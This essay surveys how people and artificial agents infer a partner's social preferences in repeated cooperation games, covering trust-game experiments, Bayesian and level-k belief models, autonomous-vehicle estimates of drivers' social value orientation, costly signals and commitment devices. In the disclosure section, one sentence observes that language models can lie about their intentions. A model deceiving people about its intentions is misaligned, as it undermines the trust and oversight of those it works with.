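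In the main experiment's mixed groups, about half the members had shown that they would repay cooperation. Cooperation in these groups started between the levels of the other two kinds of group, but fell over the games to about the level of groups in which nobody had shown this. The threshold worked out earlier for players who dislike being ahead may explain the fall. In a group of ten with five prosocial members, four of each prosocial member's nine possible partners are prosocial, or 44%. At a continuation probability of 0.6, a player with a β of 0.8 needs a 36% chance that the partner will cooperate, so 44% is enough. A player with a β of 0.5 needs 50% and stops cooperating, which makes the others less likely to meet a cooperative partner.

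Prosocial and selfish groups differ in both a person's own preferences and those of their partners. We can roughly separate the two effects using the mixed groups. If their selfish members cooperated 18% of the time, as in the selfish groups, their prosocial members must have cooperated about 52% of the time to produce the average of 35%. On that assumption, having prosocial preferences raises cooperation from 18% to 52%, and having only prosocial partners raises it to 72%.

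This dependence on partners may explain why earlier researchers found so little evidence of social preferences in repeated games. They usually measured each person's generosity and checked whether generous people cooperated more. But a conditional cooperator surrounded by defectors will defect, so in mixed groups this test can miss the effect of social preferences even when it is large.

Kölle and colleagues conclude that organisations can gain from grouping people by type. In the main experiment, cooperation averages 45% across a prosocial and a selfish group, compared with 35% in mixed groups. But when nobody announced the groups' composition, the same calculation gives 45% for sorted groups and 46% for mixed ones. At the higher continuation probability, it gives about 63% and 67%. If the mixed groups in those experiments were also about half prosocial, sorting there mostly shifted cooperation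 between groups without raising the average.

### Why did the announcement matter so little?

Telling prosocial players that their partners were also prosocial raised cooperation only from 68% to 72%, a difference that could easily be chance, even though in theory they need this information. The gap between the groups was present in the first of the twenty games, so players can't initially have been making up for the missing information by learning from experience.

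The most likely explanation is that people already expected others to resemble them. The conditional cooperators in Miettinen and colleagues' experiment thought that 67% of others would repay cooperation. At a continuation probability of 0.6, a prosocial player with a β as low as 0.4 needs only 57% confidence to cooperate, so 67% is enough. The announcement would raise the player's confidence to nearly 100% without changing the choice. Selfish players mostly expected defection and would have defected anyway. In the sorted groups, these biased beliefs happened to be correct, and early games would have confirmed them.

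In mixed groups the same bias misleads prosocial players, so announcing that some members had chosen to defect should discourage them. Cooperation was lower with the announcement (35%, against 46% without it), but the difference isn't statistically significant. Kölle and colleagues estimate that 68% of players in the announced mixed groups always defected, compared with 42% in the unannounced ones. Testing the explanation properly would mean asking participants before the first game what they expect.

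The small effect helps rule out another explanation for the main result. Telling people that they are among cooperators might create team spirit or make cooperation seem like the norm, whatever their preferences. If that were the main cause, the gap should have shrunk when the experimenters didn't tell them.

When each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, a 50% chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is enough to make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. Selfish groups still cooperated only 40% of the time, and about half of their members' choices were consistent with always defecting. The prospect of more rounds made cooperation possible, but many players apparently didn't trust each other enough to try it.

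### Do people cooperate to build a reputation?

In the reputation theory of Kreps and colleagues, selfish players cooperate early in a game of known length because the partner might take them for reciprocators. Andreoni and Miller tested this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by varying how unsure players were of their partners. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) describe the experiment's four versions in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. "Partners" played twenty games of ten rounds, keeping the same opponent within each game. "Strangers" played 200 single rounds. The other two versions were like Partners, except that players had a chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, 50% in one version and 0.1% in the other.

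Cooperation was highest when players had a 50% chance of meeting a machine and lowest among Strangers. By the end of the session, more than 60% of players in each of the repeated versions cooperated in the first round, and fewer than 10% did so in the last. The theory predicts roughly this pattern. Concern for other people can't explain why a greater chance of meeting a machine should increase cooperation. Kahn and Murnighan also varied the chance of meeting a programmed opponent and found consistent results.

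The design shows less clearly why players responded, because the computer treatment encourages cooperation for two reasons. A selfish player who thinks the opponent is probably a tit-for-tat machine should cooperate because the machine will cooperate in return. Selfish players may also imitate reciprocators to influence what a human partner believes, which is the theory's more distinctive claim.

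Andreoni and Miller also found that cooperation among Strangers persisted through all 200 rounds, even though these players could not build a reputation. They infer that the population contains a significant number of real altruists. In the published version (1993), they add that players' beliefs about the chance of meeting an altruist may be accurate, in which case selfish players are imitating altruists who actually exist.

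Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, found less support for the theory. They had 40 people play 20 single games, arranged so that no choice could affect how a later opponent behaved. Another 30 people played two ten-round games after some practice with single ones. In the last ten single games, 22% of choices were cooperative, compared with 52% and 57% in the two repeated games. Repeated play clearly increased cooperation, but not in the way the theory predicts. The theory allows no cooperation after either player has defected, and none by a selfish player in the last round. Only 3 of the 30 pairs kept to this pattern, and almost a quarter of players cooperated in round ten.

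The first of these tests is stricter than it looks, because players make mistakes. Cooper and colleagues estimated that players they classed as selfish made the "wrong" choice 14% of the time in single games. If people made mistakes that often in the repeated games, only about 5% of pairs would make all twenty of their choices without one. Some mistakes wouldn't break the pattern, but a pass rate of 10% is still weak evidence that players weren't reasoning as the theory assumes. The timing of the fall in cooperation is harder to explain by mistakes. In the version of the theory that Cooper and colleagues fitted, cooperation falls below 10% by round five, because players reveal one after another that they are selfish. In the experiment, it stayed above 50% through round nine.

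Experience accounts for part of the disagreement. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed data from five experiments, including these two, and added a new one. People gradually learned "threshold strategies", which means cooperating conditionally up to some round and defecting from then on. Among Andreoni and Miller's Partners, play consistent with such a strategy rose from 29% in the first game to 79% in the twentieth, and last-round cooperation fell from 14% to zero. Cooper and colleagues' players had only two games to learn, so much of their last-round cooperation might have disappeared with practice.

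Once people have learned threshold strategies, they start to defect earlier from one game to the next, though sometimes very slowly. Embrey and colleagues find that beliefs change a good deal from game to game as people learn how others play, whereas the original theory assumes that players start every game with the same prior. They also show that the number of rounds matters mainly because it affects how confident players must be in their partner to try cooperating. They compared a four-round game with a mild temptation to defect and an eight-round game with a strong one, chosen so that both required the same confidence. Over the first fifteen games, 49% of players opened with cooperation in each version. Over the next fifteen, the rates were 45% and 57%, respectively. If people cooperated only because they couldn't reason backwards from a distant last round, cooperation should have been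 clearly more common in the longer version from the start.

### Cooperation with the doubt removed

Cox and co-authors (2015) removed the uncertainty that the reputation theory depends on. According to Embrey and colleagues, Cox's team used a repeated sequential dilemma and showed first movers how their partner had behaved as a second mover in an earlier experiment. If the record shows that a second mover is selfish, he has no reputation to protect, so the first mover should refuse to cooperate with him, while cooperating with known reciprocators as before. In a game long enough for unknown partners to cooperate, revealing types should therefore reduce cooperation overall, but cooperation increased.

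The result counts against the theory as an account of how people reason, but a record of past play doesn't directly reveal someone's preferences. If Ben cooperated until round eight last time, Ana learns that he may be selfish and that he is probably safe to trust until round eight. The design removes some doubt about both his type and his strategy, so it can't show which doubt held first movers back. Cox and co-authors explain the result in terms of strategy. In their account, players reciprocate up to a round chosen in advance and then defect. They choose that round from a simple guess about when the partner will stop, without considering how the partner might be reasoning about them.

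Kagel and McGee (2016) found direct signs of such thinking by having teams of two play against each other and reading what the team members wrote. Teams tried to predict when their opponents would defect so they could defect one round earlier, and didn't account for their opponents having the same idea. This would explain why cooperation unravels a round at a time instead of all at once.

Some people never defect first, even after long practice. Mao and co-authors (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays, far more practice than in any of the other experiments. Players at first defected earlier and earlier in each game, but this trend mostly stopped after about a week. Around 40% of them behaved as conditional cooperators, who never defected before their partner did, even when this cost them significant money. They are unlikely to have misunderstood the incentives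 after hundreds of games, and selfish players protecting a reputation would have defected in the last round.

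## How can an agent work out a partner's preferences from its behaviour?

Some people cooperate until their partner stops, and others defect at the first good opportunity. Ana can't see which kind Ben is, but she can watch what he does and update her prior with Bayes' rule. The hard part is estimating the likelihoods, which are the probabilities that each type would have acted as he did. They depend on how consistent Ben is, how far ahead he looks and what he thinks about her.

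### One update in the trust game

Suppose Ana sends Ben 5 dollars in the trust game. The experimenter triples this to 15, and Ben returns 9, or 60%. Because the money is tripled, Ana breaks even on any investment if Ben returns a third of what he receives.

Her prior can come from how other people have played. In a meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin, trustees returned 37.2% of what they received on average, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, use these figures as a human benchmark for language models, and their updating rule suits Ana too. It treats every dollar Ben receives as a separate trial, in which he returns the dollar with some fixed probability. Ana's uncertainty about that probability takes the form of a Beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions.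 Parameters of about 6.3 and 10.7 match the published mean and spread. They act like a memory of 17 earlier dollars, of which trustees returned 6.3, so

estimate = (6.3 + dollars returned) / (17 + dollars received)

Before Ben acts, Ana estimates his rate at 0.37 and expects about 1.12 dollars back for each dollar she sends. After he acts, her estimate rises to 15.3/32, or 0.48, and she expects 1.43 dollars back. The chance that his true rate is below one third falls from about 38% to 5%.

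That is a big change for one decision. The rule counts Ben's choice as 15 pieces of evidence, almost as many as the 17 in the whole prior. But he didn't decide 15 times whether to return a dollar. He decided once how to divide a sum, and the result depends on the unit in which Ana counts it:

| What counts as one observation | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole decision | (6.3 + 0.6) / (17 + 1) | 0.38 |
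| Each dollar | (6.3 + 9) / (17 + 15) | 0.48 |
| Each cent | (6.3 + 900) / (17 + 1,500) | 0.60 |

The right weight depends on how much a person's returns vary from one occasion to the next. If Ana counts dollars, she in effect assumes that the share Ben returns out of 15 dollars would vary by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 1 point if she counts cents. She could measure this variation if she had records of the same people playing several times.

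The prior may also be too narrow. If the 11.4 points describe the spread between study averages, individuals vary more than that, and one action should change Ana's estimate more. The prior's shape is also doubtful. The rule gives less than a 1% chance that a trustee keeps all 15 dollars, as a selfish one would. *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought* (Xiang, Ray and colleagues, 2012) reports that the most common choice among trustees is an even split. A smooth hump around 37% may therefore be a poor description of most trustees, even if it fits the average well.

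### From actions to motives

A return rate describes what Ben does in one game. If Ana estimates his preferences instead, she can also predict him in games with other payoffs. To do this she needs the probability that a person with given preferences takes a given action. Most models assume that people usually choose the option they value more but sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when the difference in value is large. For two options,

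chance of cooperating = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (value of cooperating − value of defecting)))

where s measures how reliably people pick the better option.

Suppose Ana has cooperated in the running game and Ben is either selfish or prosocial, where the prosocial type dislikes being ahead, with a β of 0.6. Cooperating is worth 15 to both types. Defecting is worth 25 to the selfish type and 10 to the prosocial type. If s is 0.3, the selfish type cooperates 5% of the time and the prosocial type 82%. Ana initially thinks there is a 44% chance that Ben is prosocial. Her estimate rises to 93% if he cooperates and falls to 13% if he defects. If s is 0.1, people make more mistakes, and her estimate rises only to 65% or falls only to 29%. An agent that underestimates how often people make mistakes will therefore infer too much from a single action.

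Estimating preferences is useful when the stakes change. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator rose from 25 to 35 euros, Ben would cooperate only if his β were above 0.57, instead of above 0.4. With a β of 0.5, he would cooperate in the old game and defect in the new one. Ana could predict this change if she had estimated his β.

People seem to predict their partners' moves in a roughly Bayesian way. *Neural implementation of computational mechanisms underlying the continuous trade-off* (2022) compares eighteen models of how cooperatively people behave towards a partner. In the models that fit, a player learns to predict the partner's next move and reciprocates that predicted move rather than copying the last one.

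### When the partner is also working you out

So far Ben has simply acted on his preferences. In a repeated game he may also act to influence what Ana believes, and she may suspect this. In interactive belief models, each player therefore has to infer the partner's beliefs as well as their preferences. Those beliefs may include beliefs about the player's own beliefs, and so on without end, so the models limit how deeply players reason. A level-0 player learns about the partner's type but ignores that the partner is learning too. A level-1 player assumes that the partner is at level 0, and a level-2 player assumes that the partner is at level 1.

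Ray, King-Casas and colleagues (2008) built such a model in *Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games*, for a ten-round trust game in which the investor gets 20 dollars each round. Trustees have a β of either 0.3 or 0.7, and the 0.3 type returns nothing in the last round. In one simulated game, the investor initially considered the two types equally likely and sent 15 dollars. The trustee, who was actually the 0.3 type, returned 30 of the 45 dollars she received. The investor's belief that she was the 0.7 type rose to about 75%, and his best next move was to send all 20. She then returned less, and he cut back. In rounds five and seven, she tried to coax him into investing again.

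The same model can also be used to infer players' types and depth of reasoning from a record of real play, by searching for the values that best explain it. Ray and colleagues classified 102 pairs this way. On simulated players, the method distinguished cooperative trustees from uncooperative ones well but tended to overestimate how deeply trustees reasoned.

Xiang and colleagues extended the analysis to 195 pairs and classified 102 investors as level 0, 49 as level 1 and 44 as level 2. Level-0 investors sent little throughout and earned significantly less than the others. Level-2 investors sent a lot at first and cut back near the end. Brain scans gave some support to the distinction. In level-0 investors, activity in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, tracked the gap between the repayment they expected and the one they got. In level-2 investors, it tracked the gap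 between what they sent and what they thought the trustee expected them to send.

Investors also appeared to reason less deeply when the trustee had borderline personality disorder, a condition that disrupts relationships. Erratic partners might discourage deep reasoning, but the two groups of investors also differed. Those who played anonymous healthy trustees were students at Caltech and Baylor College of Medicine, while the experimenters recruited those who played trustees with the disorder to match the trustees' socioeconomic status.

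Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015) reanalysed the same data in *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* and found weaknesses in the earlier model. That model divides each player's options into five, so a random guess has a 20% chance of being right. It gave investors' actual choices a probability of about 30%, but only because it assumed that level-0 investors never learn. Without that assumption, it did worse than guessing. Its fit to trustees was not significantly better than chance.

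The new version lets players differ in how many rounds ahead they plan, and it gives the actual choices of investors and trustees a probability of about 31%. In its simulations, foresight matters as much as depth of reasoning. A level-0 investor is fooled by a trustee who returns generously at first in order to take more later. A level-2 investor recognises the danger and reduces his offers sooner. But if he plans only two rounds ahead and the trustee plans seven, she exploits him for almost the whole game, because he assumes that she plans no further ahead than he does and so can't recognise a longer scheme. Trustees who plan only two rounds ahead are poor deceivers because they start taking more too early.

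Hula and colleagues also use a rule that updates beliefs much more slowly than Bayes' rule would if a partner's type is fixed. Each of their three types starts with a count of 1, and each round adds the probability that this type would have done what the partner did. A type's probability is its share of the total count. Suppose the partner repeatedly does something that the three types would do with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the third type from 33% to 60% after one round and to 99.9% after ten. The counting rule raises it to 40% after one round and 54% after ten, and never past 60%. An agent that uses the counting rule stays uncertain in case the partner changes, but it ignores good evidence if the partner doesn't.

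Partners change, sometimes because of what the agent has done. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018), in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, found that the 2015 model overestimated by about 30% how much investors would send to trustees with borderline personality disorder. One investor sent nothing after a poor return in round three, and again after another poor return in round six. The 2015 model reproduced the first of these drops to zero in only 11% of its simulated runs, and the second in only 13.5%.

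The revised model adds irritation. A return that is worse than expected makes an irritable investor more likely to stop planning ahead, disregard what he has learned about his partner and punish her. A return that is better than expected calms him. In simulations, a trustee who knows that he might be irritable makes amends with a generous return, while one who doesn't know this fails to do so and earns little for the rest of the game. With this addition, the model reproduces the two collapses in 43% and 53% of runs. It has seven parameters for each player and only ten choices to fit them to, so it could be fitting noise, although it does better on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

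The revision also allows for investors who keep money back because they dislike risking it, which an observer could mistake for distrust. This reluctance may be specific to dealing with people. *Trust Games and Beyond* (2019) describes an experiment by Houser and colleagues in which people's attitudes to risk explained their choices when the odds were known, but were not systematically related to how much they trusted a person.

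### Artificial agents that infer types

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of working with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on a method beforehand. A type-based agent handles this by keeping a list of possible partner types, each with its own goals or strategy. It gives more weight to the types that have predicted the partner's behaviour well so far, and chooses the action with the best weighted average result across the list.

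Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator on these lines. Its utility is

own payoff + (probability that the partner is the same type) × partner's payoff

A Bayesian Reciprocator starts by assigning a 50% probability to its partner also being a Bayesian Reciprocator, and divides the rest equally among the other types on its list. In the main simulations, these are a selfish type and an altruist that always values others' payoffs as much as its own.

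Suppose Ana is a reciprocator, who withholds help from players she thinks are selfish, in a game where a player can pay 1 to give the other 3. If Ben gives first, he is probably not selfish, and her belief that he is like her rises to about two thirds. If he refuses first, he is probably selfish. But if she refused before he did, his refusal is ambiguous, because a reciprocator who thought she was selfish would also refuse. Her belief that he is like her again becomes about two thirds. Ana has to know what Ben believes about her to tell whether his refusal was justified or selfish, but his belief depends on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by having the agent compute what an outside observer would believe after seeing everything that both players saw.

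In simulated populations where successful types spread and every encounter had different payoffs, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when pairs met at least three times. Over nine rounds, it outcompeted selfish agents until the rate of accidental actions reached about 30%. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, simple strategies such as tit-for-tat broke down once that rate passed 10%. When agents met only once but could watch each other's dealings, the Bayesian Reciprocator still did well, unless observers misperceived 7.5% or more of what they saw. Observers who unknowingly see different things form different beliefs, which undermines the outside-observer shortcut.

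The starting belief matters more when cooperation is expensive. In the running game, cooperating costs 10 euros and gives the partner 15, so a Bayesian Reciprocator cooperates only if it is more than two thirds sure that its partner is also a reciprocator. If two of them start at 50%, both defect. Each then thinks the other is unlikely to be an altruist, but a selfish agent would also have defected, so each still thinks the other is twice as likely to be a reciprocator as to be selfish. Their belief therefore never rises above two thirds, and they defect forever. If they had started at 70%, they would have cooperated from the first round. The problem hardly arises in the main simulations, because an agent there typically pays about 1 to give about 6.

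Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the agent's behaviour without adopting it. That holds for the selfish type they simulate, which maximises its payoff in each encounter separately, but not for a selfish partner who looks ahead and cooperates until near the end. In the earlier example with an s of 0.3, each cooperative reply multiplies the odds that Ben is prosocial by about 17, so two replies raise Ana's probability that he is prosocial from 44% to 99.6%. If a selfish Ben would also have cooperated because more rounds were coming, the replies are not evidence of his type, and her probability should stay at 44%. The likelihoods have to reflect what each type would do in the whole game, including its remaining rounds.

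If the agent becomes sure that a partner is an unconditional altruist, and so not of its own type, it puts no weight on that partner's payoff and will exploit it.

In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, Shah and Pashea (2026) give their agent a richer list of possibilities. Active inference is a framework that treats perception and choice as parts of one process of inference. The agent plays a trust game with four partners, each with a hidden type and a hidden stance towards it. The first three columns of numbers show how often a partner cooperates. The last two show what the agent should believe after one response, if it starts by giving each type a probability of 25% and the three stances probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%.

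| Type | Trusting | Neutral | Hostile | Belief after cooperation | Belief after defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 95% | 80% | 55% | 34% | 13% |
| Reciprocator | 90% | 70% | 30% | 29% | 20% |
| Exploiter | 70% | 35% | 10% | 16% | 37% |
| Random | 60% | 50% | 35% | 21% | 30% |

A single response is weak evidence of a partner's type here, because every type sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects. An investment breaks even if the partner cooperates two thirds of the time. The agent initially puts the chance of cooperation at 57.5%, and one cooperative response raises it to 66% if the partner's stance stays the same, just below the break-even point. A trusting exploiter and a neutral reciprocator both cooperate 70% of the time, so the agent can tell them apart only by how they behave when their stance changes.

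The agent keeps a separate measure of how well its model of each partner has been predicting, and acts more decisively on models that have predicted well. It can therefore be as confident about a partner who reliably defects as about one who reliably cooperates. This confidence can become outdated when a partner changes. In one test, an exploiter that had been trusting turned hostile in round 31, and confidence from the earlier rounds kept influencing the agent's choices. The agent still earned more in this test than a version without the confidence measure. When free to choose its partners, it picked the cooperator 30% of the time and the exploiter 24%, so inferring types did little to help it choose better partners.

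### Reading other drivers

Drivers often have to guess whether another driver will make room for them. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) estimated other drivers' social value orientation, an angle that describes how much weight they put on others' outcomes. Their program predicts the path a driver would take at each possible angle, finds the angle whose path best matches the real one, and uses it to predict what the driver will do next. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) credits Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues with bringing social value orientation to robotics.

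Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 recorded motorway merges. A program that assumed every driver was selfish but responded to others had 5% less squared error in its predicted positions than one that ignored interaction between drivers. The reduction was 18% when the program used the best single angle for each driver, and 25% when it re-estimated the angle continually.

It is less clear that the angle measures a preference. In one merge, the driver in the target lane looked selfish at first, prosocial a few seconds later when he dropped back, and selfish again once the other car was in, whereas scores on the psychological test barely change in a week. The merging drivers also looked more competitive than the others, perhaps because anyone whose lane is ending has to push in. The angle may mostly reflect whether a driver is currently giving way, which is useful for avoiding a collision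 but less useful for predicting how he would behave elsewhere.

Later systems have the same difficulty. *SocialTraj* (2025) updates a belief about each driver's angle from recent motion. In its example, a driver travelling at 16 metres per second moves towards a lane where the car he must coordinate with is travelling at 7. When he brakes, the estimate of his angle rises to almost 45°, the value for someone who cares equally about both drivers. But a selfish driver would also brake to avoid a crash. Unless the system already accounts correctly for how much drivers want to protect themselves, it will interpret self-protective braking as concern for the other driver. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) estimates the angle for pedestrians as well as vehicles, partly from how their speed differs from the human average, but speed alone can't distinguish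 a selfish person from one in a hurry.

### Unknown goals and missing types

*SocialDriveGen* (2025) makes a related criticism of the single angle: it gives similar scores to a selfish driver and a reckless one who cares little even for himself. The paper adds that drivers usually can't see each other's goals. A considerate driver can therefore look after another's safety and comfort, but he can't help with a destination he doesn't know.

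Ignoring hidden goals makes people look worse than they are. Suppose 70 of every 100 drivers are considerate and let others in unless they are in a hurry, and 14 of those 70 are in a hurry. The other 30 never let anyone in. An agent that sees a driver refuse should put the chance that he is considerate at 14 in 44, or about 32%. If it doesn't account for hurry, it will put the chance at zero and may treat him as inconsiderate the next time they meet.

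In an assistance game, by contrast, a person and a machine both aim to fulfil the person's goals, but only the person knows what they are. The machine learns about the goals from what the person does, and it has reason to ask or wait when unsure. The person has no reason to mislead the machine and may even exaggerate their actions to make a goal clear. Ana can't assume that Ben is this cooperative, because he may want her to misjudge him.

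An agent can also fail because its partner's true type isn't one it considers. Suppose Ben returns cooperation 60% of the time, at random, but Ana considers only a type that does so 90% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. After 100 responses, 60 of them cooperative, she will be more than 99.9% sure that he is the 90% type, because it fits the responses slightly better than the other, and more responses in the same proportion will make her surer still. She will then cooperate with him in the sequential running game and earn 9 euros a round on average, less than the 10 she would get by defecting.

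She can catch the mistake by checking her predictions against Ben's behaviour as well as comparing types. If Ben were the 90% type, she would have seen about 10 defections instead of 40. Shah and Pashea's confidence measure could help detect such mistakes, since it falls when a partner's behaviour is surprising. However, their simulations don't test it on missing types, because the agent's list contains every type it meets, with the correct probabilities.

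### Evidence that a cautious agent never sees

All these methods need behaviour to learn from, and Ana won't see any from Ben if she is too suspicious to send him anything. Similarly, in a motorway merge simulated by Schwarting and colleagues, the estimate of the other driver's angle was vague while the cars had little effect on each other, became accurate during the merge and drifted from the true value afterwards.

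Caution can even make a pessimistic belief come true. In the game Shah and Pashea designed, partners become more hostile when the agent invests little. A neutral reciprocator cooperates 70% of the time. After one round in which the agent invests nothing, that falls to 47% on average, while after a full investment it rises to 72%. These numbers are assumptions, but people also sometimes respond to suspicion with suspicion.

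The value of finding out can justify a risk that would be foolish in a single meeting. Suppose Ana moves first in a sequential game that she and Ben will play n times, and that he either always returns cooperation or always defects. She can cooperate once and then continue only if he reciprocated. If he did, she earns 15 euros in every round. If he didn't, she gets nothing in the first round and 10 in each later one. This beats defecting throughout if the chance that he reciprocates is above

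2 / (n + 2)

This is the familiar two thirds for a single meeting, 17% for ten meetings and 9% for twenty. If Ben is selfish but imitates a reciprocator for a while, she learns less from the test, but she also loses less, because he returns her cooperation during that time.

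## Can disclosure, promises or choice of partner replace guesswork?

Testing Ben by cooperating with him puts Ana's money at risk, so she might prefer to ask him whether he is prosocial or selfish. In the running game, she learns nothing from his answer. Suppose she moves first and he can talk to her beforehand. Persuading her to cooperate raises a prosocial Ben's payoff from 10 euros to 15 and a selfish Ben's from 10 to 25, so both types will claim to be prosocial. Ana should therefore still put the chance that Ben is prosocial at 44%. Asking artificial agents about their intentions raises the same problem, since language models can lie about them too.

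Talk is more useful when players know each other's types and are unsure only of each other's plans. Suppose Ana and Ben move at the same time and both have a β of 0.6. If Ben plans to defect, he gains nothing by convincing Ana that he will cooperate, because defecting is worth 10 to him whether she cooperates or defects. So she has little reason to doubt him if he says he will cooperate.

Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found a similar contrast in simulations. Their agents sent signals and inherited rules about which signals to cooperate with. In a game where mutual cooperation is the best result for each player, nearly everyone came to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, signals that elicited cooperation became common, but exploiters then adopted them and the signals stopped working. Cooperation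 survived, but mostly in encounters where one player exploited the other. Sending a signal reduced a player's score by at most 0.5 points, while exploiting a cooperator earned 4 points more than mutual defection.

### How expensive must a signal be?

Suppose Ben can burn money in front of Ana, and she will cooperate only if he does. A selfish Ben would burn up to 15 euros to win her cooperation, but a prosocial Ben would burn only up to 5. Any sum that would deter a selfish Ben would therefore also deter a prosocial one. To distinguish the two types, a signal must cost a selfish Ben more than 15 euros and a prosocial Ben less than 5.

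A gift to charity might do this. A selfish Ben would lose more by giving 16 euros than he could gain from Ana's trust. A prosocial Ben who cares about the charity might feel each euro given as a loss of only 25 cents, or 4 euros in all, and think the gift worthwhile. But if he felt each euro as a loss of 40 cents, he would keep his money, and Ana would think he was selfish. The pair also lose overall, because they give up 16 euros to gain 10 from cooperating.

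If the relationship is longer, an entry fee can keep out a swindler who plans to cheat once and vanish, but not a selfish Ben who cooperates until the last round. Suppose the fee is 20 euros and there are ten rounds. A prosocial Ben gains 5 euros in every round, or 50 in total, so he would pay the fee. The swindler gains only 15, so he would not. But a selfish Ben who returns Ana's cooperation for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gains 60, so he would pay it too.

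A small cost to sending messages can still help players coordinate. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) points out that free messages barely change which outcomes are possible, because the existing population may already be sending all of them. A slightly costly message goes unused until it brings a benefit, so newcomers can adopt it as a "secret handshake" and cooperate with others who send it. If players also see at least two of a partner's past actions, and defecting gains them more against a defector than against a cooperator, cooperation becomes the only stable outcome. The running game narrowly fails the condition on gains, because defecting gains a player 10 euros in both cases.

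Some cues are informative even though giving them requires no sacrifice. According to *Signaling emotion and reason in cooperation*, people expect those who rely on emotion to cooperate more than those who rely on reason, and they are generally right. Such a cue is safe to use only while selfish people can't easily copy it.

A deposit lets Ana rely on Ben's cooperation without learning his preferences. If Ben forfeits 11 euros whenever he defects on Ana, exploiting her is worth only 14 euros to a selfish Ben, so he cooperates. Somebody must hold the money and judge reliably whether he defected.

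### Revealing preferences on condition

Suppose instead that Ben can prove his preferences or stay silent, but can't fake them. Prosocial second movers would then reveal themselves, and Ana would take silence as a sign of selfishness. At a prior of 44%, a selfish Ana would defect on everyone without such proof, but with it she would cooperate with the 44% who came forward.

People may have good reasons not to disclose their preferences, though. An employer who learns the lowest wage a worker would accept can offer only that wage. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases like this and finds that being able to disclose evidence can leave a person worse off in some equilibria.

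DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example in which two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10. Country 2 would win with a probability of 70% if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, so its expected payoff from fighting is 60 if strong and 20 if weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong. If country 1 offers 20, a weak opponent accepts and a strong one fights, which leaves country 1 with 68 on average. Offering 60 would prevent war but leave country 1 with only 40. Country 1 therefore offers 20, and war breaks out a fifth of the time.

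If country 2 is strong, it could prove this by letting in inspectors. But the inspectors would also find a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. And country 1 would offer no more than 60, which is what country 2 could already expect from fighting. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each player submits a device, such as a computer program, that can respond to the other player's device. It controls both what the player does and whether the player reveals its type. In this example, the devices could follow these rules:

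1. If the other device follows the same rules, reveal my type to its owner.
2. Once the types are known, divide the territory 70–30 in country 2's favour if it is strong and 30–70 if it is weak, and leave the weak point alone.
3. If the other device follows different rules, reveal nothing to its owner and fight.

Each country then gets 10 more than it would by fighting, whether country 2 is strong or weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices like these can support any feasible outcome, efficient or not, that gives every type at least as much as it could secure if the others hid their types from it and punished it.

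Earlier theories, by Kalai and colleagues and by Forges, allowed players to make their actions conditional on each other's commitments but not to prove their types. That isn't enough to guarantee peace here. A weak country 2 would claim to be strong, so both types would have to receive the same share. That share would have to be at least 60 to keep the strong type from fighting. Country 1 would then keep at most 40, which is less than the 52 it can get on average by going to war.

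In the running game, commitments about actions are enough to secure cooperation. Suppose Ana submits a program that cooperates if Ben's program is identical and otherwise defects. Even a selfish Ben does best to submit the same program, because he gets 15 euros instead of 10. A prosocial Ben would submit it too, so Ana's belief that he is prosocial stays at 44%. If she later lends him money without such a program, she again has to guess what he prefers. Commitments about actions can replace knowledge of a partner's preferences only when every type of partner would accept the same deal.

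### What the devices require

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will punish a harmless partner whose code differs by a comma. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also design programs that simulate each other and cooperate if the other does. To stop the simulations from going on forever, each program sometimes discloses and cooperates unconditionally, with a small probability ε. This makes it slightly exploitable. The most a partner can gain by deviating is

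highest payoff in the game × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

In the running game, that comes to about €0.51 if ε is 1% and €2.70 if it is 5%. A smaller ε is safer but makes the simulations run deeper before they stop.

Verification is a bigger obstacle. Ana has to know that the code Ben shows her is the code that governs his behaviour, and Ben has to show it without revealing his type before she has met his conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that artificial agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the devices allow. They acknowledge that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and commitment power that their theory assumes.

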